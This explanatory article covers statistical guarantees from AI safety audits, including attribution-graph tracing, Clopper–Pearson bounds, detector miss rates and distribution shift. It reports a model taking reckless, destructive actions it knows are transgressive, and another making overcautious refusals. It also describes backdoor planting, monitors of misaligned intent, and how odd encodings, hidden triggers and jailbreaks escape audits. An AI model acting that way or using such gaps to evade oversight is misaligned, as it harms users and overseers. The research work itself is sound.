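# Probabilistic guarantees from AI audits that sample prompts and circuits

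## What an interpretability audit samples and what a guarantee would say

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text, called the prompt, and writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training sets the network's many numerical weights automatically, and nobody writes down the procedure that the finished network follows. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to recover that procedure from the network's internal activity. An interpretability audit applies these methods to a safety question. Researchers pick some prompts, trace what the model computes on each, and look for mechanisms that could cause harm. They can trace a few hundred prompts, or a few thousand with automated help, but the model will receive vastly more when it is used.

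Suppose an auditor draws 300 prompts at random to check a model that will answer a billion. The auditor first has to specify the input distribution, D, which is the probability distribution over prompts that a guarantee covers. Here, D describes what the model's users will send. The detector is the rule, person or model used to decide whether an output (or, in some audits, an internal mechanism) counts as harmful. The failure probability, p, is the chance that the model's output on a prompt drawn from D counts as harmful. If p is one in a million, the billion answers will contain about a thousand harmful ones, but the 300 test prompts have roughly a 1 in 3,300 chance of producing at least one.

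That arithmetic is the main reason to examine a model's internals, since a dangerous mechanism might be visible on prompts where it does no damage. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that its tracing methods can sometimes flag worrying reasoning steps that are not clear from a model's replies.

### Building an attribution graph for one prompt

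In these models, attention layers move information between token positions, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at each position with many artificial neurons. A single neuron typically responds to many unrelated things, so neurons are poor units for explaining a model. Researchers often work instead with features, units that are inactive most of the time and often match something a person can name, such as Texas or a tendency to output a capital city.

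A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections said to produce a given behaviour. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the part of the model's computation graph that remains after discarding whatever was irrelevant to the output of interest. A circuit's faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour when run on its own. Some circuits represent a whole task. For example, the automated system in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) starts from a task, 20 prompts that exercise it, and a circuit that researchers have already identified. An attribution graph covers much less. It shows the internal features that led a model from one prompt to one output, normally a single token, so a 200-token reply has 200 such graphs.

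Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out the method at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They start by training a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLPs. Each of its features reads the model's internal state at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If a_k stands for the activity of the features at layer k, and W_{k→ℓ} for the weights through which they write to layer ℓ, the imitation of the MLP output at layer ℓ is

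ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} W_{k→ℓ} a_k.

Training penalises the squared distance between ŷ_ℓ and the true output. It also penalises feature activity, so that few features fire at once. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7 percent.

Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs gives a replacement model. It is a rough stand-in. For a small 18-layer research model, the best replacement gave the same most likely next token as the original on half of a varied set of test prompts. (The researchers kept only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 percent confidence, which removes the easy cases.)

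To match the original model more closely, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for a single prompt. They copy the attention patterns and normalisation scaling factors that the original model produced on that prompt, and hold them constant. At every layer they add an error term equal to whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. The local model's outputs then match the original's exactly on that prompt, but the match is built in, so it is no evidence that the two work in the same way. They compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and drifts away from it elsewhere.

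Holding those parts constant also makes the remaining interactions linear, and this is what gives the arrows in the graph a definite meaning. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

A_{s→t} = a_s · w_{s→t},

where a_s is the activity of the source on this prompt and w_{s→t} is the strength of the connection in the local model. Add up all the edges arriving at a feature and the total is its input before thresholding. The graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the candidate output tokens and the error terms. Error nodes send edges out and receive none, so a trace that reaches one stops there.

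Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning keeps the nodes and edges that most influence the output. At the default settings, the pruned graph has about a tenth as many nodes and explains about 20 percent less of the behaviour, but it can still contain hundreds of nodes. Researchers then read examples of text that activate each feature, label the feature, and group features with similar roles into "supernodes".

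Lindsey and colleagues illustrate the result with a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes it with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas promote features for Texas, and these combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also contains a more direct path from Dallas to Austin.

The graph describes the stand-in, so it is a hypothesis about the original model. The researchers test it by intervening on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, activity in the Texas features fell, while activity in the features for naming a capital barely changed. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features, the model answered "Sacramento".

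Such tests are persuasive about the main steps but much weaker on detail. Ameisen and colleagues usually disturb a whole supernode at a time, try several layers, and report the layer with the largest effect. Some of the agreement is also built into the procedure, which forces the direct effects to match the graph up to the layer where an intervention ends. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the model's actual output. Ameisen and colleagues also compared the local replacement model with the original under the same disturbances. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would be perfect agreement), but the discrepancies grew with every further layer.

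### How often tracing works, and what it costs

Lindsey and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. They added that the cases they published are successes, that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and that the selection is biased by what their tools can detect. They call the cases existence proofs. One well-tested graph, even if it wasn't randomly sampled, is enough to show that a model sometimes plans a rhyme in advance, but not how often it does so.

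If the same rate held for the auditor's 300 prompts, about 75 of the graphs would be informative. There is no particular reason to expect that, because the one-quarter figure is an informal estimate for one model, based on prompts that researchers chose rather than drew from a stated D.

The failures also follow a pattern, which matters more to an auditor than how many there are. One group occurs because the graphs hold attention patterns fixed. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "B" to a multiple-choice question, the graph traces the answer back to the letter B in the prompt but doesn't show how the model picked the right option. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) fixes part of this problem by breaking each attention score into contributions from pairs of features. It identifies "correct answer" features that steer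 attention to the right option.

Error terms cause another group of failures. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for password-stealing malware, disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal. The transcoder had learned from ordinary text and did badly on strange text. An auditor would expect attacks to use strange text too, so the prompts with unreadable graphs may well include a disproportionate share of the ones that matter.

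Reading a graph takes time and skill. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi, 2025) cites a figure of about two hours per prompt for an experienced circuit tracer, from a podcast by Neuronpedia, a platform that hosts the graphs. Anthropic put it at a few hours, even for prompts of tens of words. The estimate had hardly changed by August 2026, when *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) gave one to two researcher-hours for a full annotation. At two hours each, the auditor's 300 graphs would take one person 15 working weeks, and tracing one token from each of the billion answers would take two billion hours.

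Automating the analysis makes it much cheaper. Patel and colleagues had a language model describe the features and sort them into supernodes, which cost 3 to 6 cents for a heavily pruned graph of about 80 nodes and 61 cents for one of about 585. At those rates, 300 graphs would cost between $9 and $183. On 100 Dallas-type questions, the pipeline found the intermediate step (the state or country) in 97. It did less well on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to show the known structure. All of these tests used one small model, Gemma-2-2B. Arora and colleagues automated the description step differently and used it on Llama 3.1 8B to locate groups of neurons responsible for a jailbreak that draws out harmful medical advice.

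Labels that take little effort to produce make a larger sample possible, but what researchers can infer still depends on how they use the sample. Patel and colleagues also annotated 1,000 graphs for snippets of Wikipedia, had a second language model rate them for interest, and reviewed the top ten by hand, finding two that were interesting. This is a sensible way to find things to study, but it doesn't show what fraction of the 1,000 graphs are interesting, because nobody reviewed the other 990.

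### The guarantee, and three things to sample

The auditor would like to be able to say, with confidence 1−δ, that p is at most ε on D. Here ε is the highest failure probability that the evidence leaves open, and δ is the accepted risk that the bound is false. The confidence describes the procedure, not any single result. If many auditors each drew their own 300 prompts and calculated ε by the same rule, on average at most a fraction δ of them would report a false bound. With 300 prompts, no failures and 95 percent confidence, ε is about 1 percent, but p would have to be one in a billion for the expected number of failures in a billion answers to be only one.

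The statement guarantees nothing about any individual prompt, and it stops applying if users start sending prompts from a different distribution. It also counts only the harmful outputs that the detector catches. If the detector misses half of all harmful outputs, the bound still holds for the detected ones, but the real rate of harm could be up to twice the bound.

Prompts are the obvious thing to sample, and a bound on p needs them drawn from D. The model's outputs are a separate source of chance, since most systems choose each token at random from the probabilities that the model assigns, and the same prompt can get a safe reply on Monday and a harmful one on Tuesday. The elicitation probability of a prompt x, written q(x), is the chance that this fixed prompt produces the target behaviour when the model's output is sampled. Averaging it over the input distribution gives the failure probability:

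p = E_{x∼D}[q(x)].

Very different models can have the same p. One model might fail every time on one prompt in 10,000 and never on the rest, while another fails one time in 10,000 on every prompt. Both have p = 0.0001, and sampling one reply to each of 300 prompts cannot distinguish them. Sending one ordinary prompt 10,000 times would probably expose the second model's fault but almost certainly miss the first's. The difference matters a lot for security, because an attacker who learns a prompt that makes the first model fail can trigger the failure at will.

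Internal mechanisms are the hardest to sample because there is no list to draw them from. The auditor instead samples prompts and observes the mechanisms the model uses on them, so frequently used mechanisms appear repeatedly and rare ones hardly at all. Circuits can also differ between prompts within the same task. In a 2025 review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe attribution graphs as "execution traces". A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 without showing how it adds numbers in general.

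Random prompts do not guarantee a random sample of mechanisms either. If only the 75 informative graphs enter the auditor's catalogue, it describes the mechanisms that current tools can read. An auditor who found all 75 harmless could conclude that the mechanism was harmless on a quarter of the sampled prompts, but could not draw a conclusion about the rest. Bounding p from this result would also require assuming that every harmful output depends on a mechanism the detector would recognise, and that the trace would have shown that mechanism. The malware example is direct evidence against relying on the second assumption.

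### Why safety cases ask for a bound

The demand for a numerical bound comes largely from safety cases, which the UK AI Safety Institute defined as structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. In 2024 Anthropic published sketches of safety cases for future models able to sabotage their own evaluations. It wrote that a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably infeasible, but that a safety case should support a checkable conclusion, "ideally a bound on the probability of catastrophe". A bound is useful because developers run a finite number of tests on a model that will then be used far more times, and whether a given failure probability is tolerable depends on how many uses there will be and how bad each failure is.

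One of the sketches relies on interpretability. Its hypothetical developers learn features for every layer of the model and identify those of high concern, such as an intent to carry out a harmful plan. They monitor these features during deployment and end any session in which one activates. The central claim is that this monitoring will, with high probability, detect any concerning reasoning that occurs consistently enough to cause a bad outcome.

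To support the claim, the developers test the features on three models trained to misbehave, and run contests in which a red team tries to get a misaligned model past the checks. For a sampling argument, they also measure how many training examples it takes to plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a specific trigger sets off) and how many repetitions it takes to learn a feature. They then learn features from enough of the training data that the features behind a backdoor planted with that many examples should appear.

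Anthropic judged that none of its sketches fully dealt with the risk of sabotage, and it assigned no probabilities in them. For the interpretability sketch, it listed missing features as a problem that seemed hard to solve. It also doubted that any set of features would activate on harmful plans but not on harmless text, since a feature for malign intent can be expected to activate when the model writes about Voldemort. The misalignment in deliberately misaligned models might not resemble misalignment that arises by itself, in which case success on those models would be weak evidence about p on the real D.

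Interpretability has since become part of Anthropic's assessments before release. In February 2026 Anthropic reported experimenting with attribution graphs in the alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Later that year it wrote that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware at the time that the actions are transgressive. A handful of well-chosen cases can establish that something like this happens. The overall verdict, however, is stated as a level of risk. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes Claude Fable 5, the company's most capable general-access model, as posing "very low alignment risk". That verdict can draw on many kinds of evidence, but it includes no ε, so no count of failures on a stated D could show it to be wrong.

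## What a random sample of prompts can guarantee

To produce an ε, an auditor needs only a fixed number of random prompts, one reply to each, and a count of the failures. The calculation requires no access to the model's internals and no assumptions about how the model works. It does depend on how the auditor draws the prompts, judges the results and decides when to stop, all of which are harder to get right in an audit that reads circuits.

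### The bound from a clean sample

Draw one prompt from D and sample one reply. The reply is harmful with probability p and harmless with probability 1−p. If the auditor repeats this n times independently, the chance that every reply is harmless is (1−p)^n. A larger p makes a clean sample less likely, so after seeing one the auditor can rule out every value of p for which

(1−p)^n ≤ δ.

The smallest such value is the bound:

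ε = 1 − δ^{1/n}.

With n = 300 and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.99 percent. If p were higher than that, an auditor would have less than a 5 percent chance of drawing a clean sample and so reporting a false bound.

For small p, ln(1−p) is close to −p, so ε is roughly ln(1/δ)/n. At 95 percent confidence, ln(1/δ) is ln 20, or about 3, which gives ε ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) credits bounds of this kind to Clopper and Pearson in 1934 and to Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983. It also cites a 1993 warning by Littlewood and Strigini that demonstrating very small failure probabilities takes very many trials.

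If the model answers a billion more prompts from the same distribution D, an upper bound of 1 percent allows ten million harmful answers. The true number could also be zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that sampling gives only a trivial lower bound when no harmful output appears.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) measures the same weakness by asking how far a clean result should shift someone's beliefs. If the two hypotheses are that a model fails on 1 percent of prompts or on half a percent, then 520 prompts without a failure (the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests) lower the odds on the worse hypothesis about 14-fold. If the two rates are one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the same result lowers the odds only about 1.3-fold.

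### When some failures turn up

The Clopper–Pearson interval extends the argument to samples with failures. If k of n prompts fail, the auditor rules out every p for which k or fewer failures would have had a probability of δ or less. The bound is the ε that solves

Σ_{i=0}^{k} C(n,i) ε^i (1−ε)^{n−i} = δ,

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i prompts from n. With k = 0 the sum has one term and gives the zero-failure bound again. Software usually computes ε as the 1−δ quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k+1 and n−k, the form that appears in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026).

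One failure in 300 prompts raises the bound from 0.99 to 1.57 percent. Three failures raise it to 2.56 percent, although the observed rate is 1 percent. To certify a failure rate below 1 percent, an auditor needs 299 prompts if none fail and 473 if one does.

Many studies also report a lower limit and divide δ between the two limits, which raises the upper one slightly. For 50 clean prompts at 95 percent confidence, the upper limit is 5.8 percent if it is reported alone and 7.1 percent if it is reported with a lower limit.

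### What the bound costs in graphs

If the detector is a person reading attribution graphs, each draw takes about two hours for a single output token. The table assumes one graph per prompt and a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Clean prompts | Bound on p (95% confidence) | Failures allowed in a billion answers | Graph reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million | 600 hours |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 6,000 hours |
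| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 | 6 million hours (3,000 person-years) |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 | 6 billion hours (3 million person-years) |

Automated labels for three million graphs would cost between $90,000 and $1.8 million at the 3 to 61 cents a graph that Patel and colleagues paid, though a person or a machine would still have to judge whether each labelled mechanism was harmful. Checking outputs by machine is already routine at this scale. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) scored a million random samples for each of 50 prompts in every configuration it tested, and the whole set of tests took about two weeks on eight GPUs.

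So reading graphs is worth the effort only where they reveal something that outputs don't. Suppose a dangerous mechanism is active and recognisable on 1 percent of prompts but causes harm on only one in a million. Reading 300 graphs has a 95 percent chance of exposing it, whereas checking 300 outputs would almost certainly miss it. Without such an early sign, reaching probabilities far below 1/n requires methods that concentrate on the inputs most likely to cause failures.

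### Missed failures and unreadable graphs

The results so far assume a perfect detector. If the detector instead catches each harmful output with the same probability s, a randomly drawn prompt produces a detected failure with probability sp. Then 300 prompts with no detected failures bound sp by 0.99 percent, and p by 0.99/s percent. If the detector catches a quarter of failures, the bound on p is about 4 percent, or up to about 40 million harmful answers in a billion.

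Unreadable graphs can raise the bound far more. Say the auditor can interpret 75 of the 300 graphs, all of which look harmless, but not the other 225. If the unreadable graphs could hide anything, the auditor has to count each of them as a possible failure. With 225 failures in 300, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the failure rate is about 79 percent.

A detector that misses failures at random still catches about a quarter of them. If p were 20 percent, about 60 of the 300 prompts would fail and the detector would catch about 15, so catching none is strong evidence that p is lower. If the misses come from unreadable graphs instead, all 60 failures could be among those graphs, and the 75 readable ones would show none. Three million prompts with no detected failures lower the upper bound on p to four in a million when misses are random, but if three quarters of the graphs stay unreadable,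 no amount of data can bring the bound below 75 percent.

The two calculations use nearly the same amount of evidence. If unreadable graphs were no more likely than readable ones to hide a failure, the auditor could discard the 225 prompts with unreadable graphs and treat the other 75 as a smaller random sample, which gives a bound of 3.9 percent. If failures are at most five times as common on prompts with unreadable graphs as on the rest, the bound is 3.9 × (1/4 + 5 × 3/4), or roughly 16 percent. The auditor would need a reason to assume a factor of five, and the disguised malware request, whose graph is full of error nodes, is a reason to fear that the factor is large.

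Auditors can measure s by testing the detector on known failures. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* does this for automated judges that screen for attacks, applying the Clopper–Pearson formula to the number of malicious examples that a judge misses. Suppose a detector catches all 100 known failures in such a test. If the 5 percent error allowance is split equally between the two estimates, the detector's miss rate is at most 3.6 percent, the rate of detected failures is at most 1.22 percent, and p is at most 1.27 percent.

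That works only if the 100 known failures are a random sample of the failures the model would produce on D. Few such failures are available when a model rarely fails, and failures planted by researchers may be easier to recognise than those the model produces on its own.

An auditor can also correct the detector during the audit. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) has an automated judge score every output and people check a random subset. Each human correction is weighted by the inverse of the probability that its output was selected, so people can check doubtful cases more often without biasing the average. Every output needs some chance of being checked, and the interval widens as the smallest such chance shrinks.

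### Prompts that resemble one another

The zero-failure formula treats every prompt as an independent trial. But many test sets contain families of prompts written from the same template, and a model that handles one prompt in a family safely will probably handle the others safely. Kaur adjusts for this with the design effect, 1 + (m−1)ρ, where m is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation between results within it. If the auditor's 300 prompts form 30 families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The prompts are then equivalent to about 158 independent ones, and the bound is about 1.9 percent instead of 1 percent. If all ten prompts in a family always gave the same result, the auditor would have only 30 independent trials and a bound of 9.5 percent. Kaur regards this adjustment as an approximation and recommends modelling the correlation directly.

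Repeated replies to one prompt raise a similar problem. Kaur examines the model card for Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 held-out prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The 95 percent interval for the proportion of such prompts is 0.33 to 3.09 percent. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. A user receives one response, so p depends on the rate per response, which nobody can calculate from the card.

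Red-teamers, who attack a model to find its faults, often choose each probe based on the model's last reply. Kaur counts a hundred such probes by one expert as a single trial. A second trial requires starting over with no information from the first, preferably with a different person.

### Choosing prompts and deciding when to stop

Suppose a model fails on exactly 1 percent of prompts, just above the bound given by 300 prompts with no failures. A batch of 300 has a 4.9 percent chance of containing no failures, which is within the permitted error. But an auditor who finds a failure, blames the test set and draws a new batch gets another 4.9 percent chance. Over 20 batches, the chance that at least one has no failures is 63 percent. Reporting only that batch would be misleading, even though the arithmetic on it is correct.

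Extending a sample after a disappointing result causes a milder form of the same problem. To certify a failure rate below 1 percent, an auditor can require no failures in 299 prompts, at most one in 473, or at most two in 628. Each rule alone wrongly passes a model that fails on exactly 1 percent of prompts slightly less than 5 percent of the time. An auditor who tries all three in turn, stopping at the first pass, wrongly passes it 9.3 percent of the time. An auditor willing to continue this way indefinitely is certain to pass it eventually.

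Choosing new prompts based on earlier results also changes the distribution. Following up near misses is a sensible way to find failures, but the count then no longer estimates p on D. Dropping a topic because its graphs are hard to read, or because it has already produced a failure, usually biases the count downwards.

The simplest remedy is to fix n, δ, the detector and the method of drawing prompts before the test begins. Exploration can still come first, provided its prompts are excluded from the final count. *Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation* (2026) searches for bad cases, then draws its test samples independently of that search, with the error level and budget already set. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) chooses its thresholds on one portion of the data, freezes them, and certifies them on another. It also splits its error allowance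 between the two risks it bounds, so that both bounds hold together with the stated confidence. The separate data can be too scarce for a tight bound. For one small model, the bound on one of these risks was based on 41 cases, and even with no failures it was 7 percent.

Kaur wants developers to register such plans publicly before deciding whether to release a model. In nine public disclosures about frontier models, Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator.

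Stratified sampling lets the auditor sample suspicious kinds of prompts more heavily and still bound the failure rate over D. The auditor divides D into groups of known weight w_h, fixes a quota for each, and combines the separate bounds as p ≤ Σ w_h ε_h. Suppose 10 percent of prompts contain unusual encodings. A simple random sample of 300 would include about 30 of them, enough to bound their failure rate at about 12 percent. If the auditor instead samples 150 prompts from each group and gives each half the error allowance, the bound is 2.4 percent for both groups and therefore for D. This bound for D is looser than the one from a simple random sample, but the bound for the unusual encodings is much tighter.

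For auditors who want to watch the results and stop when they like, the tool is a confidence sequence. This is a series of intervals C_1, C_2, … such that, with probability at least 1−δ, every one of them contains p. Ordinary intervals offer that probability only for a single n chosen in advance. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which deals with tests of circuits by intervention, spreads the error allowance over all possible stopping points:

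δ_n = 6δ/(π²n²), with half-width b_n = √(ln(2/δ_n)/(2n)).

The values of δ_n add up to δ, so the chance that any interval ever misses the true failure rate is at most δ. Covering every interval makes the upper limit much looser. After 300 clean prompts it is 16 percent, and a limit of one in a million would take about 33 trillion prompts. Most of this looseness comes from Hoeffding's inequality, the general result behind the formula, which doesn't use the fact that failures are rare. If the auditor keeps the same schedule but puts δ_n into the exact zero-failure formula, the limit after 300 clean prompts is 4.8 percent. Planning only five looks, with 1 percent of error allowed at each, would lower it to 1.5 percent.

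A sequence of this kind can also bound the elicitation probability q(x) when an auditor repeatedly samples replies to one prompt. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses such a sequence to decide whether the risk of a false answer to a given input is within a set limit.

### When users send different prompts

Let D′ be the distribution of prompts after release, and suppose that no prompt is more than Λ times as likely under D′ as under D. The new failure probability is

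p′ = Σ_x D′(x) q(x) ≤ Λ Σ_x D(x) q(x) = Λp.

A shift with Λ = 10 therefore turns a bound of 1 percent into 10 percent, and the auditor would need ten times as many clean prompts to restore the 1 percent bound. The worst case occurs when all the failures lie on prompts that became ten times as likely, which an attacker has an incentive to bring about.

If users send a prompt that D never produces, D(x) is zero and no finite Λ works. The auditor can count such prompts separately and use the bound p′ ≤ Λp + u, where u is the share of deployment prompts that the test can't draw and Λ covers the rest. With Λ = 2 and u = 1 percent, a bound of 1 percent on p gives a bound of 3 percent on p′. Testing more prompts from D doesn't reduce u, and a model that fails only on a hidden trigger could have all its failures on prompts that D never produces.

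Real test sets can differ greatly from ordinary use. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two public collections of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure of textual similarity, prompts within the benchmarks scored about 0.18 against one another and about 0.06 against the real queries. However, the benchmarks' designers did not expect the harm to come from ordinary use. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the benchmarks with.

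A change in inputs can have a large effect even when the task looks the same. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested models that answer questions about images, using simulated driving scenes and 200 samples per condition. One question asked Qwen2-VL whether a right turn was possible, which it always was. The 95 percent interval for the probability of a correct answer was 78 to 88 percent in clear weather and 3 to 10 percent in heavy rain. The errors were overcautious refusals to make a safe turn. Both intervals may be valid, but a test that draws only clear scenes has no finite Λ for rain, and nothing in its certificate would show the drop in accuracy.

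*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) tested whether confidence thresholds set on one question set still limit errors on another. The models state their confidence and defer questions when it falls below a threshold. The thresholds were set on ARC, a collection of science questions, to keep the error rate at or below 20 percent. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, Llama 3.1 8B had an error rate of about 50 percent. There was a partial warning sign on ARC, where a Clopper–Pearson test certified no threshold for Llama. The test did certify thresholds for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, but on TruthfulQA the two models exceeded the target by 10.8 and 1.3 percentage points, respectively.

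### Certificates for language models

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, used these intervals to certify six models from 2024 and 2025 against harmful conversations. Their main test has 68 scenarios involving cybercrime or chemical and biological harm. Each scenario has one harmful objective and a pool of 100 related but milder questions. They define four random processes for assembling conversations from this pool. The first picks questions at random and sometimes adds a jailbreak. The second moves between questions of similar meaning, and the third also steers the last question towards the objective. The fourth moves closer to the objective when the model answers and further away when it refuses. The statistics remain valid despite this adaptation because each trial is a whole conversation and each conversation starts afresh.

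For every scenario and process, they sampled 50 conversations, had GPT-4o judge whether any reply gave away the objective, and computed a 95 percent Clopper–Pearson interval. With random questions and jailbreaks on cybercrime, the median interval was 72 to 94 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0 to 7.1 percent for Amazon's Nova Premier. The Nova Premier interval is the result when none of the 50 conversations gives away the objective. Claude Sonnet 4 had a median interval of 0.1 to 10.6 percent on chemical and biological harm under all four processes, but about 20 to 47 percent on cybercrime under two of them.

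Fifty conversations are enough to show that DeepSeek-R1 is dangerous under these conditions, but far too few to show that Nova Premier is safe. The bounds apply to question pools that the researchers built, with every question weighted equally, and nobody knows how often real users hold such conversations. Each interval also has a 5 percent risk of error, so of the 272 intervals per model (68 scenarios times four processes), up to 14 could be wrong on average.

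*Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to bias. It took pairs of prompts that differ only in a detail such as gender, put a random prefix in front of both, and tested whether the replies differed in a biased way. Without a prefix, 99.8 percent of GPT-4's responses to one dataset were unbiased. When the prefixes were random mixtures of known jailbreaks, the average bounds on that share were 80 to 96 percent, with 50 samples per certificate. For Mistral-7B, the bounds were 92 to 100 percent with prefixes of random tokens and 22 to 42 percent with the jailbreak mixtures, so changing D moved the bounds by much more than the width of either interval.

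Their bias detector for that dataset agreed with human judges in 76 percent of cases. An auditor can't use that figure as s, because both missed failures and false alarms lower agreement. If 99 percent of outputs were harmless, a detector that never flagged anything would agree with people 99 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues' bounds likewise apply to the rate of conversations that GPT-4o labels catastrophic. To get an upper limit of one in a million from their two-sided intervals, an auditor would need about 3.7 million conversations for each combination of scenario and process, and GPT-4o would have to label none of them catastrophic.

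## Estimating the probability of rare harmful outputs

If a model passes 65,536 random prompts without a failure, an auditor can put its failure probability p below about 1 in 22,000, but can hardly tell whether p is one in ten million or one in ten billion. Low-probability estimation methods try to estimate p when it is too small to measure by naive sampling, which counts failures among random prompts. They return an estimate, p̂, without the confidence statement that comes with a Clopper–Pearson bound.

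### A benchmark with known answers

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) describes a test that compares such estimates with the true probabilities. The problem requires a model, an input distribution D that can be specified exactly, and a formal rule for which outputs count as failures. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit, and at temperature 0 it always outputs the token with the highest logit. In this test, a prompt is a failure if one chosen token has the highest logit. The chosen tokens are harmless and stand in for a harmful output. Each prompt either always fails or never does, so the elicitation probability q(x) is 1 or 0, and the only randomness comes from sampling prompts from D.

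The three models are small transformers with one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. The eight input distributions produce prompts of 21 to 34 tokens, such as random hexadecimal strings, English words drawn by frequency, or pieces of Python code ending in a colon. Each token is drawn independently, so the prompts are mostly gibberish.

To establish ground truth, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2^32 prompts (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution. They picked 256 target tokens per distribution with measured probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. For hexadecimal prompts, the two larger models had only 159 and 135 such tokens, so they used them all. Each estimator could use roughly 2^16 (65,536) model calls. If a token's probability is one in ten million, that many random prompts have only a 0.7 percent chance of producing it even once.

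### Searching for failures and reweighting them

Importance sampling draws prompts from a second distribution, r, under which failures are more common, and gives each prompt a weight that corrects for the change. Let f(x) be 1 if the model fails on prompt x and 0 otherwise. Then

p = Σ_x D(x) f(x) = Σ_x r(x) · [D(x)/r(x)] · f(x),

so an auditor can draw n prompts from r and compute

p̂ = (1/n) Σ_i [D(x_i)/r(x_i)] f(x_i).

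Averaged over many repetitions, p̂ equals p exactly, provided r can produce every failing prompt that D can.

For example, suppose a word appears in one prompt in 100,000, and the model fails on a tenth of the prompts that contain it. Then p is one in a million. The auditor takes half the draws from D and the other half only from prompts containing the word. Of 1,000 draws, about 500 contain the word and about 50 fail. Each failing prompt is about 50,000 times as likely under this mixture, r, as under D, so its weight is 0.00002. The estimate is 50 × 0.00002 / 1,000, or one in a million.

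Now suppose the model also fails, for an unrelated reason, on one prompt in 100,000 without the word. The true p is now 11 in a million, but the 1,000 draws have only a 0.5 percent chance of including one of the new failures. In nearly every run the estimate stays near one in a million, 11 times too low, and the 50 failures don't reveal the error. In the rare run that does include a new failure, its weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 2,000 in a million. The average over all runs is still correct, but that is of little use to an auditor who does only one run.

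Wu and Hilton built two estimators of this kind. Both use gradients, which measure how the target token's logit responds to small changes in the input.

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) adjusts each position in the prompt separately. It draws a batch of prompts and averages the gradients to get a score s_i(v), a linear estimate of how much placing token v at position i would raise the target's logit. It then makes helpful tokens more likely:

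r_i(v) ∝ D_i(v) · exp(s_i(v)/T),

where D_i is the original distribution at position i, and a smaller T gives a stronger push. The method draws the next batch from the new distribution, updates the scores and repeats, for 256 batches of 256 prompts. Its weakness is that it ignores interactions between tokens. If the target appears only when the last two tokens match, no adjustment to single positions will capture the rule.

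Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the prompt as a whole, with r(x) ∝ D(x) · exp(M_t(x)/T), where M_t(x) is the target's logit. This distribution can't be sampled directly, so MHIS takes a random walk through prompts. Each step picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit prompts in proportion to r in the long run. The proposal step comes from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for finding jailbreaks. Wu and Hilton note that any red-teaming method can become an estimator this way if the weights can be computed.

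### Extrapolating from activations

The other approach, activation extrapolation, runs the model on random prompts, fits a probability distribution to the resulting internal activations or logits, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the target. It doesn't need to find a failing prompt.

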